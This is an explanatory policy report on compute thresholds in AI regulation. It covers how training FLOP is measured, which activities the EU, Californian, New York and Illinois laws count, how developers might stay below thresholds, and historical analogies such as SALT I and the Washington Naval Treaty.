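# Which compute and capability metrics an AI governance regime should count or exclude

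## What a governance regime counts, and what makes a measure usable

In AI regulation, a threshold is the measured value above which a rule applies. The best-known thresholds are for the computation a developer uses to train a model, and they lie between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations. Legislators have also used a developer's revenue, and the United States government for a time wanted reports on large computing clusters. Each of these numbers depends on a less visible decision about which activities, models, owners or places count toward the total. That accounting boundary can matter as much as the number itself, because a developer who may leave out half of its computation in effect faces a threshold twice as high.

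### Operations, speed and the life of a model

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on a computer. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. The two abbreviations are easy to confuse. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the computation used in training to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's FLOP/s rating then corresponds to the car's speed.

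Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked case. One Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week of running flat out. At that rate ten such chips would need about a year to reach 10^23 operations, a thousand chips a year to reach 10^25, and ten thousand chips a year to reach 10^26. (Real training runs get less than the rated speed out of their hardware, so the true numbers of chips are higher.)

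A developer uses computation at several stages. The first and usually the largest is pre-training, which adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that make it up, until the model predicts very large amounts of data well. Post-training then refines the model, for instance through fine-tuning on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Once people are using the model, every answer requires some inference compute. A single answer uses far less computation than the training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that, over time, the answers from a service with hundreds of millions of users can use several orders of magnitude more. Legislators and researchers disagree about which of these stages belong in the training total.

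### Measuring one thing in place of another

Training compute is a proxy, something officials measure in place of what they care about. The height bar at a fairground ride is another proxy. The operator wants to know whether the harness will hold a child and whether the child will sit still. Finding that out properly would take time and some expertise, so an attendant checks the child's height instead. The bar works because height roughly tracks what matters, anyone in the queue can check it, and children can't make themselves taller to get on the ride. It also fails in predictable ways, excluding short, sturdy ten-year-olds and admitting tall, thin ones who can slip out of the harness.

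With AI models, more steps separate what is measured from the risk it stands for. Training compute correlates with loss (a model's error when it predicts data), loss correlates with capability (what the model can do), and capability correlates with risk. Heim and Koessler examine each correlation, find none of them perfect, and conclude that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk".

The link from compute to loss is the firmest, and researchers have measured it many times in curves called scaling laws. Capability improves less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* accepts that this may be so but argues that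 people often need to know an all-or-nothing result, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. The link from capability to risk is looser still, since it depends on who wants to misuse a model, how many of them there are, and how well everyone else has prepared.

### Three jobs for one number

Officials can use a measure to select models or companies for scrutiny, to set an upper limit, or to track where the technology is going. Selection is the most common use. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer may build a model that passes 10^25 FLOP but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes proposals that include an upper limit, under which nobody could develop or deploy a model above some amount of training compute, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational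 consortium working on safety.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, served mostly to inform. Companies had to tell the government about planned training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of any safety tests, though the order itself did not oblige them to run the tests. (It selected too, of course, since somebody had to decide whose plans to ask for.)

A measure can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another. If a training compute threshold triggers testing, the developer of a harmless model loses some time and money showing that it is harmless. If the same threshold is a cap, the developer can't build that model at all, while a competitor with better algorithms may build a dangerous one using less compute than the cap allows. Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties regulators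 attach to it should be. They make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a handful of rich firms, and on that basis would accept requiring the very largest cloud providers to check their customers' identities.

The number of people who use a model, by contrast, is a good indication of how many would suffer if it failed. But nobody knows that number before release, and it has no bearing on a model stolen from the developer's servers before then. Actual harm is the most accurate measure for a record of past trends, because it is the risk that has come true, but it can be measured only after the fact, too late to select or limit anything.

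"Effective compute" adjusts raw computation for improvements in algorithms. Heim and Koessler think it suits companies deciding internally when to test their next model. They advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers have not agreed how to calculate it and outsiders lack the access needed to do so.

### Four things to count, and five ways to judge them

Most rules and proposals use one or more of four quantities: the computation used to train a model, the model's results on capability evaluations (tests of what it can do), the size of its developer, or a stock of AI chips. Training compute and test results describe a model, while revenue or research spending describes a company. A stock of chips shows what its holder could do but not what the holder has done, since the same cluster can train a new model or run an old one for customers.

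Heim and Koessler offer criteria for comparing such quantities. Their reasons for each criterion matter because most later disputes about boundaries are about one of these criteria.

- Correlation with capability and risk. Without it the rule catches the wrong models, however tidy the measurement.
- Early availability. Some duties, such as guarding a model against theft during training, are worthless if they begin afterwards. Developers plan large runs carefully because they cost millions, so they know the compute figure in advance.
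- Cost of measurement. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design or from records of hardware use, with little effort.
- Outside verification. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs.
- Resistance to evasion. With a given design and algorithm, a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model. Evasion costs the evader the very thing the regulator was worried about.

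They add that a measure should rise with the developer's costs, so that small firms and universities stay out of scope. California's legislature has since written a similar list into law. SB 53, the state's frontier AI act (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's copy), requires the Department of Technology to advise every year on whether to update the act's definitions, and to prefer definitions that people can apply early, simply, and from outside the company.

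Heim and Koessler graded training compute, capability evaluations and nine other measures, but not developer size or chip stocks. The grades below for developer size and chip stocks are this report's own judgments, based on Heim and Koessler's criteria.

| Criterion | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Developer's size (revenue) | Stock of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Low | Low to medium |
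| Early availability | Before training | Before release, not before training | Before training | Before training |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Outside verification | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Resistance to evasion | High | Low to medium | Medium | Medium |

Revenue correlates poorly with risk because a young laboratory with rich investors and few customers can train a very large model, while a supermarket chain with billions in sales may train nothing. It is inexpensive to measure and easy to verify because accountants already produce the figure. The American state laws use a $500 million revenue threshold alongside compute to reserve the heavier duties for large developers. Chips are easier to inspect because they are physical objects, but renting them or holding them abroad complicates any count. Their correlation with risk depends entirely on what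 their holder chooses to run.

Heim and Koessler grade capability evaluations only half a step above training compute on correlation with risk, which matters most, but one and a half to two steps below it on resistance to evasion. Their preference for compute as the first measure rests heavily on that pattern, so a reader who thinks evaluations track risk much better than compute does could reasonably disagree. They also judge evaluations more harshly in their text, which calls them difficult to measure, easy to circumvent and difficult to verify, than in their table, where the grades are mostly "medium". A company can evade evaluations by choosing which ones to run, or by building a model that does badly on the test but well at the task.

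The "high" for compute's resistance to evasion looks like the grade most open to challenge. It assumes a fixed algorithm, and a developer can also reach the same ability with less training compute by shifting spending from training to use, letting the model work longer on each answer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* raises this possibility. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece defending compute thresholds, concedes that OpenAI's o1 pointed to such a shift, and suggests that regulators might respond by counting reinforcement learning or even inference.

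### Two errors and who pays for them

A threshold on a proxy will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler call a rule overinclusive when it catches many harmless models and underinclusive when it misses many dangerous ones.

Regulating harmless models costs their developers money and takes up regulators' time, because regulators have to read what the developers submit. The size of the burden depends on where the compute threshold is set. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about 70 million dollars at 10^26 operations and 7 million at 10^25, counting only chip rental for the final run, at a rate they admit is optimistic. At the same rate, a run of 10^23 operations costs about 70,000 dollars. A requirement to commission expert testing would be a minor expense for the developer of the 10^26 model, but it could cost the developer of the 10^23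 model more than the training did.

The number of developers affected changes just as sharply. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models over the 10^23 threshold and another 126 that were possibly over it. The legal news site Mondaq reported in 2026 that there were only a handful at 10^26.

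When a rule misses a dangerous model, the people harmed usually had no part in building or buying it. In some fields, a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoided toxic molecules. When its users reversed that setting, it generated tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours, including known biochemical agents. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also took very little computation to train by the standards of large language models.

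The 2023 US executive order set a separate, much lower compute threshold for biological models, presumably with such cases in mind. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also cover many laboratories, and researchers have little evidence that these tools become consistently more dangerous with more compute.

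Lowering a threshold misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Developers with a pointless duty are easier to hear from than people whom a missed model would harm, because the developers notice the duty on the day the law takes effect, whereas the people at risk do not yet know who they are.

A second stage of testing can reduce both errors, at least for models above the compute threshold. Regulators use compute to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide what the developer must do. Heim and Koessler recommend this order, as does the piece in Transformer. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked whether officials should look at a system's actual risks regardless of how much computation went into it. The piece responds that somebody still has to choose which systems to examine, and that examining all of them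 would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no danger, which only the largest companies could manage.

The reply has some merit, but it depends on new dangers appearing first in the largest training runs. A model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, so better tests won't detect its dangers. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem. In the opening findings of SB 53, they state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

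### The numbers in law

The table lists the training-compute thresholds in the main enacted laws as of early October 2026, with the rescinded American order for comparison.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of passing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, if the model also generates language, or images or video from text | Sign that the model is general-purpose; documentation, transparency and copyright duties | Duties apply since August 2025 |
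| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "high impact capabilities"; evaluation, risk, incident and security duties | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | "Frontier model"; transparency and incident reports | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | "Frontier model"; similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
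| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | "Frontier model"; similar duties, plus yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

The two European thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, serve different purposes. The European Commission uses 10^23, together with the kind of output, to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so compute there is a proxy for breadth more than for danger. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission's working paper set this threshold at 10^22 and the final guidelines raised it to 10^23. The Commission's experts had looked at eight reference models, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5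 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model with a billion parameters needs about 10^23. Some commentators confuse the two thresholds. Mondaq's account of the Illinois act, for example, gives 10^25 as the EU's threshold for all general-purpose models, which would leave out every model between 10^23 and 10^25.

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that it does. A provider may still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and it can change the threshold. The American states instead made compute part of the definition. In California, whether a general-purpose model is a frontier model depends on whether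 it exceeds 10^26 FLOP, regardless of its capabilities. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the same threshold in New York, where a late amendment brought some of the act's key definitions into line with California's. Illinois, the third state, passed its act in 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of it to the two earlier laws.

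California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU text mentions only floating-point ones, so a training run done in integer arithmetic would count under the state laws but, on a literal reading, not under the EU's. Heim and Koessler had advised the EU to say simply "operations". The difference hardly matters while nearly all training uses floating-point arithmetic. The US federal government now has no numerical threshold. A more recent executive order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, and Mondaq reports that it leaves the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models it covers.

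## How leaving something out of the count changes behaviour

Suppose two kinds of work would give a developer the same model, and a rule counts only one of them. A developer near the threshold can then avoid the rule's duties by moving some work to the uncounted kind. Even if the uncounted kind is rather wasteful, the move saves money as long as the waste costs less than the duties would. A developer could make this choice through ordinary budgeting, without acting in bad faith.

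### Four ways to end up under the line

Developers can get under a threshold in ways that look alike in a compliance file but have quite different effects on the model.

In real substitution, the developer pre-trains less and makes up the difference with something outside the count, such as post-training (where a rule exempts it) or running the model longer for each answer. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that several such activities can reduce training compute by amounts ranging from a fifth to a factor of ten or more, though they caution that researchers ran the underlying experiments for other purposes.

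Exempting one kind of training from the count gives developers a reason to relabel their work. Pistillo and Villalobos note that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in their amount, their data and their effects. If a rule counts pre-training but exempts fine-tuning, a developer could reclassify the last stretch of pre-training as fine-tuning without changing the work itself. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, gives a related example in which a small change to the training data changes a model's legal class. Under the Biden order, a developer could limit the amount of biological sequence data to keep its model out of the biological class, and the threshold that then applied was a thousand times higher.

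A developer can avoid a compute threshold by splitting one project into several, each below the threshold. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require a report on any run between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs without oversight. A hundred runs of just under 10^22 would total nearly 10^24 without requiring a report, so the treaty's effectiveness depends heavily on what counts as one run and on whether anyone could combine the results into one good model. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found no evidence that combining separate models saves compute.

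The simplest response is to stop just below the threshold. A developer trains to 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP and releases a model a little weaker than planned. If the threshold is a cap, this is what the regulator wanted, but if it triggers testing, officials miss a model almost as strong as those they test.

These responses leave different evidence. Erben and colleagues point out that measurements based on hardware records capture everything a developer ran on its own chips, whatever the method, but can't separate the operations by purpose. An inspector with those records could spot a large gap between the chips' total and the declared figure, but would then have to work out whether the gap was honest exempt work or ordinary training under another name. If the developer had stopped short instead, the records would show no such gap.

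### A worked case

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a rule sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of counted training, and a developer wants the ability that 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of it would produce. The rule exempts an activity from the count, and each operation used for that activity adds 80% as much ability as an operation of counted training.

If a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP for counted training and 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP for an exempt activity that is 80% as effective per FLOP, the model ends up as capable as one trained with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP (0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.3). The developer declares only 0.9 × 10^26. The total compute used is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 10^25 more than counted training alone would have needed to produce an equally capable model.

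If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for 2 dollars an hour, one chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 operations. The detour's extra 10^25 operations then take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about 14 million dollars. The direct run would have cost about 181 million dollars, so the detour adds a little under 8% to the cost.

The detour would cost half as much at Heim and Koessler's rate of 7 million dollars per 10^25 operations. Most of the difference comes from assumed efficiency. Their figure implies that an Nvidia H100 chip sustains roughly 70% of its rated speed, whereas Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60%. The detour costs between 9 and 28 million dollars across that range, at 2 dollars per chip-hour.

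The result depends much more on how effective the exempt activity is. The extra compute is (E − c) × (1/e − 1), where E is the ability the developer wants (in counted FLOP), c is the counted training it does, and e is the effectiveness of the exempt activity. The table keeps E at 1.3 × 10^26 and c at 0.9 × 10^26.

| Effectiveness of exempt activity | Exempt compute needed | Total compute | Extra cost |
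|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | None |
| 80% | 0.5 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | $14 million |
| 50% | 0.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | $56 million |
| 20% | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | $222 million |

The top row also describes relabelling, which costs nothing in compute because the work is the same.

Whether avoiding a duty is worth 14 million dollars depends on what the duty requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that when the duty is only to register a model, the worst outcome is that some companies do more paperwork than legislators intended. If compliance takes ten staff a year at 400,000 dollars each, it costs 4 million dollars, so a developer would lose money by spending 14 million to avoid it.

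Delay raises the cost of complying much faster than paperwork does. A developer whose model would earn 10 million dollars a week loses about 14 million in a ten-day delay. A duty that delayed release by a month would make the detour worthwhile at 80% effectiveness, though not at 50%. Under a cap, the developer can't build the model directly at all, so it might find even the bottom row of the table acceptable.

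The American state laws weaken the incentive in another way. Many of their duties apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, any model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that already has one such model avoids only the duties specific to the next model by keeping it below that threshold.

A constant 80% is a simplification. A developer trying to reach a given ability at the lowest cost will already divide its spending so that the last dollar spent on each activity adds about the same. Shifting a little of that spending to the exempt activity costs almost nothing extra, but each further shift costs more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the extreme example of running a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the inference compute, most of which the user might be unable to use well. The extra cost also depends on how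 far above the threshold the developer wants to go. Even at a steady 80%, a developer that wanted the equivalent of 5 × 10^26 would pay about 142 million dollars extra to stay at 0.9 × 10^26. An exemption therefore mostly causes the regulator to miss models slightly above the threshold, while the largest ones remain expensive to hide.

### Does evasion limit itself?

Heim and Koessler argue that evasion is self-limiting because a developer who trains with less compute ends up with a weaker, and usually less dangerous, model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler class that as natural progress rather than circumvention.

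The policy writer Dean Ball is much less reassured. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he points out that compute is a cost, and businesses try to cut costs with or without a law. He compares compute thresholds with rules based on company size, such as the parts of the Dodd-Frank Act that treat American banks differently according to their capital. Firms generally want to grow, so they have a reason not to shrink below a size threshold. But developers already want to use less compute, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

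Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, made a similar case in an essay that Cohere's policy paper draws on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of Cohere's examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but did worse than Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion.

Parameter counts exaggerate the gap between Falcon and the Llama model. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while Meta used about 15 trillion. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23. The smaller model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, rather than the twentieth implied by parameter counts. That is still a striking reduction, and larger than any in the worked case.

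The disagreement is partly about timescale, so both views can be correct. Heim and Koessler ask what a developer gives up by training less today, assuming the algorithm stays the same, while Ball and Hooker ask what developers will be able to do in a year or two as algorithms improve.

Heim and Koessler assume that a developer with less counted compute gets a less capable model. The developer in the worked case lowers its counted compute without ending up with a less capable model, and it does this with no new algorithm and more compute in total. The premise still holds for total compute, but it fails for whatever share a rule exempts, so the self-limiting argument holds only to the extent that the rule counts all the compute used.

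The example does not refute Ball's premise, because the exempt route in it costs more and no developer would take it without a threshold. Where an uncounted route is cheaper, developers use it under any rule. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which is reason enough to adopt them. A regulator can reverse the shift in the example by counting the exempt activity, but counting everything does not help with a better algorithm, because the full total for an efficient run is still small.

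### Missiles, cruisers and payrolls

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement limiting missile launchers as part of the SALT I package. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 silos for land-based missiles and have up to 710 launch tubes on submarines, while the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 silos and have up to 950 tubes. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, and neither country's total included British or French missiles.

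The agreement counted launchers strictly. Under its protocol, which the National Academies reprint, new submarine launchers above a base level could enter service only as replacements for equal numbers of older ones. But the agreement did not count warheads, so either side could put several on one missile and aim them at separate targets. By the mid-1970s the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, so its 1,054 silos held 2,154 warheads, although the number of launchers, which the agreement limited, had not changed.

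SALT I did not start this shift, however. *SALT 1*, from the Federation of American Scientists, records that the number of American launchers had not changed since 1967 and that the country was already fitting multiple warheads during the talks. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, says that the United States had developed the technology five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and that the growth in warheads seriously undercut the limits on launchers. The case is good evidence that capping one input may not hold down the result, but weaker evidence that the cap itself pushed anyone toward the other input. It probably also shows how some exemptions arise, since the side ahead in warheads had little reason to offer them for counting. The START treaty of 1991 covered both quantities, limiting each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers.

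The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows more clearly how a limit can push countries towards what it doesn't count. Article IV limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Other warships, apart from aircraft carriers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a navy could build as many of them as it liked.

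All five navies then built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which naval writers came to call "treaty cruisers". Shipbuilding had moved into a class the treaty did not count, and the new ships were close to the largest size it allowed. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added the missing limit on numbers, allowing the United States 18 of these cruisers, the British Empire 15 and Japan 12.

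Navies would have built some of those cruisers without any treaty. Britain told a naval conference at Geneva in 1927 that it needed 70 cruisers, largely to protect its trade routes. The cruisers' uniform size is harder to explain without the treaty, because five navies with quite different coastlines and duties had no other obvious reason to choose the same tonnage.

French labour law offers better statistics because there are many more firms than navies. A French firm that reaches 50 employees takes on new obligations, including a works council and a more demanding procedure for collective layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster just below 50 employees, followed by a sharp drop. They estimate that the obligations act like a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the country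 3.4% of GDP with French wages as rigid as they were, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

Part of the bulge may come from firms under-reporting their staff rather than staying small. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, of the French statistics office INSEE, found in 2010 that the clustering was weaker in payroll records than in the headcounts on firms' tax returns. The French results still qualify Ball's contrast between size rules and compute rules. Most firms want to grow, but some stop hiring, or stop reporting new hires, when one more employee would bring enough new duties.

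### When counting discourages something useful

A count can also be too broad. If an activity counts in full but adds little to a model's capability, a developer near the threshold will drop it first, even if it is useful in other ways.

Erben and colleagues illustrate this with model merging, in which a developer combines the parameters of two or more trained models into one. Some companies routinely merge parallel branches of a training run. If a regulator adds up the compute used to train each of the original models, the total can double even though the merged model is only slightly more capable.

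Suppose a base model was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a developer uses another 10^24 FLOP to train each of two specialised versions. Each version totals 6 × 10^24, well under the EU's 10^25 threshold. If the developer then merges them, adding the two totals gives 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold, though most of that sum is the base model counted twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base model once and adding only the compute used to specialise each version, which gives 7 × 10^24.

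Ball uses merging to make the opposite complaint. He describes work by Sakana AI, a Japanese company, which merged existing open-source models and got a result that scored higher than either of its parents, with very little new compute. To Ball this shows how ability can grow without showing up in a compute total. Erben and colleagues worry about a total that grows without much new ability. The technique is the same in both cases, and the complaint depends on whether the parents' compute goes into the sum. (Distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, raises the same question about the teacher.)

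The choice of rule can also favour one technical design over another. Imagine ten unrelated models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. If a developer merges them into one set of parameters, Erben and colleagues would count 10^26. If it uses them to start a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its many parts, they would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25, plus any further training. If it keeps the ten separate and picks the best answer, they would not add the totals at all. They give reasons for each treatment, and they acknowledge that the mixture-of-experts rule might let a developer hide compute. Still, a company choosing among the designs would face a tenfold difference in its legal total. (They also advise against exempting safety training, partly because it can add ability too.)

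In theory, a regulator could remove both distortions by weighting each activity by how much it adds to capability. In the worked case, counting the exempt activity at 80% produces a total of 1.3 × 10^26, and the developer gains nothing by favouring that activity. Pistillo and Villalobos come close to this approach in recommending that regulators allow for the estimated savings from particular techniques. But the right weight varies with the technique, the model and the amount already spent, and it changes as research advances. Erben and colleagues think a separate rule for every technique would be impractical. A developer can work out raw compute from chip records, while it would have to argue with the regulator about the weights.

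### What AI developers have done so far

Direct evidence that AI developers respond to thresholds is scarce. Ball and Cohere describe an incentive, but neither names a developer that changed a training run because of a threshold. Erben and colleagues considered whether companies would hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and saw no evidence that this would become common. Their group worked until June 2025, before the EU's duties applied, so it had little behaviour to observe.

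The method that worked for French firms needs many cases close to the line and a reasonably exact measure of each, and both are missing for AI at the higher thresholds. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known to be above 10^26. The measurements are also rough. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one from hardware records and one from the model's design, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The developer in the worked case cut its declared figure by about the same factor, from 1.3 to 0.9, which an outsider could easily mistake for ordinary measurement error.

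So far, there is much clearer evidence that frontier companies are increasing their training compute than that they are holding it back. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and Erben and colleagues report that companies have tended to use efficiency savings to build larger models instead of cheaper ones. Transformer noted in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. At fourfold growth a year, training compute rises from 1.0 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^26 in about ten weeks, and a leading company is unlikely to give up that much progress to avoid filing reports. If thresholds are changing any company's plans, they are most likely affecting companies with a single model near the threshold, for which all the duties would be new.

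## Which computation inside a project belongs in the training total

A developer uses compute to test ideas on small models, start large runs (some of which it abandons), generate data, train the model it means to release, and then train that model further on practice problems. Regulators, their advisers and the industry agree that the main training run belongs in the total. They disagree about much of the rest, and the same project can fall above or below 10^26 FLOP depending on what they count.

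### Turning a training run into a number

A developer who knows a model's design can work out its training compute on paper. For each token the model reads, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running a token forward through the model costs about 2 operations per parameter. The developer then runs the calculation backward to find how each parameter should change. This costs about twice as much, because at every layer the chips have to work out both the correction to the parameters and the error to hand back to the layer before. Two plus four makes six:

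C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This formula is an approximation. In a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer. Meta trained Llama mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation including attention gives 4.06 × 10^25, 6 to 7% more than the formula.

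The other method starts from the machines:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists that chip's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran for 75 days at 40% utilisation, the total is about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both the duration and the utilisation are assumptions, taken from within the usual ranges of two to four months and 20 to 60%.

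That is 0.4 × 10^25 more than the shortcut gave. Attention accounts for roughly 0.26 × 10^25 of the difference, and the rest comes from imprecise assumptions, since assuming 72.5 days instead of 75 would remove it. An error in the assumed utilisation matters far more. At 30% utilisation, 75 days yield 3.1 × 10^25, and at 50% they yield 5.2 × 10^25, so an error of ten percentage points changes the estimate by about 10^25, which is the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

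Recomputation can also make the two methods give different totals. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Redoing the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, a third more, without improving the model. An estimate from raw chip activity would include those extra operations. But Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the tokens processed per second relative to the most the hardware could process, a comparison that requires knowing the operations per token. If a developer measures utilisation this way, the hardware method already relies on the figure of 6, so the two methods are less independent than they look.

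The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across the 23 pairs of estimates mentioned earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. For estimates of 1.0 and 1.4, the mean is 1.18, and both estimates are within about 18% of it. This is a sensible way to settle a disagreement, but it improves accuracy only if the true figure lies between the two estimates. If recomputation inflated the hardware figure, the lower figure is correct and the mean is too high.

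Their study gives the geometric mean in its main text and the harmonic mean in its annex. The two are nearly equal, but a developer with estimates of 0.85 × 10^26 and 1.19 × 10^26 would be just above 10^26 by the geometric mean (1.006 × 10^26) and just below it by the harmonic mean (0.992 × 10^26). The Commission instead lets providers choose any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report.

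### Four ways to draw the boundary

The European Commission's guidelines say that, as a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. The Commission derives this rule from recital 111 of the AI Act, under which cumulative training compute covers whatever a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

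That broad total applies only to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For the 10^23 threshold, which is used to判断 whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. The same model can therefore have two training totals under one set of guidelines.

Erben and colleagues, whose study advised the Commission, suggest a narrower test, under which computation counts toward the total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They treat anything a developer could reuse for a different model, such as a standard dataset, as a general resource that shouldn't count against one model. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

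The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body supported by several leading AI developers, recommends excluding recomputation and discarded versions or branches of a model. It also allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. If a developer combines several models and trains the result further, the compute used for all of them counts. The Forum takes no position on practice attempts in reinforcement learning, data generated in-house, reward models or safety training, so how much of that compute to count depends on how its principles are interpreted.

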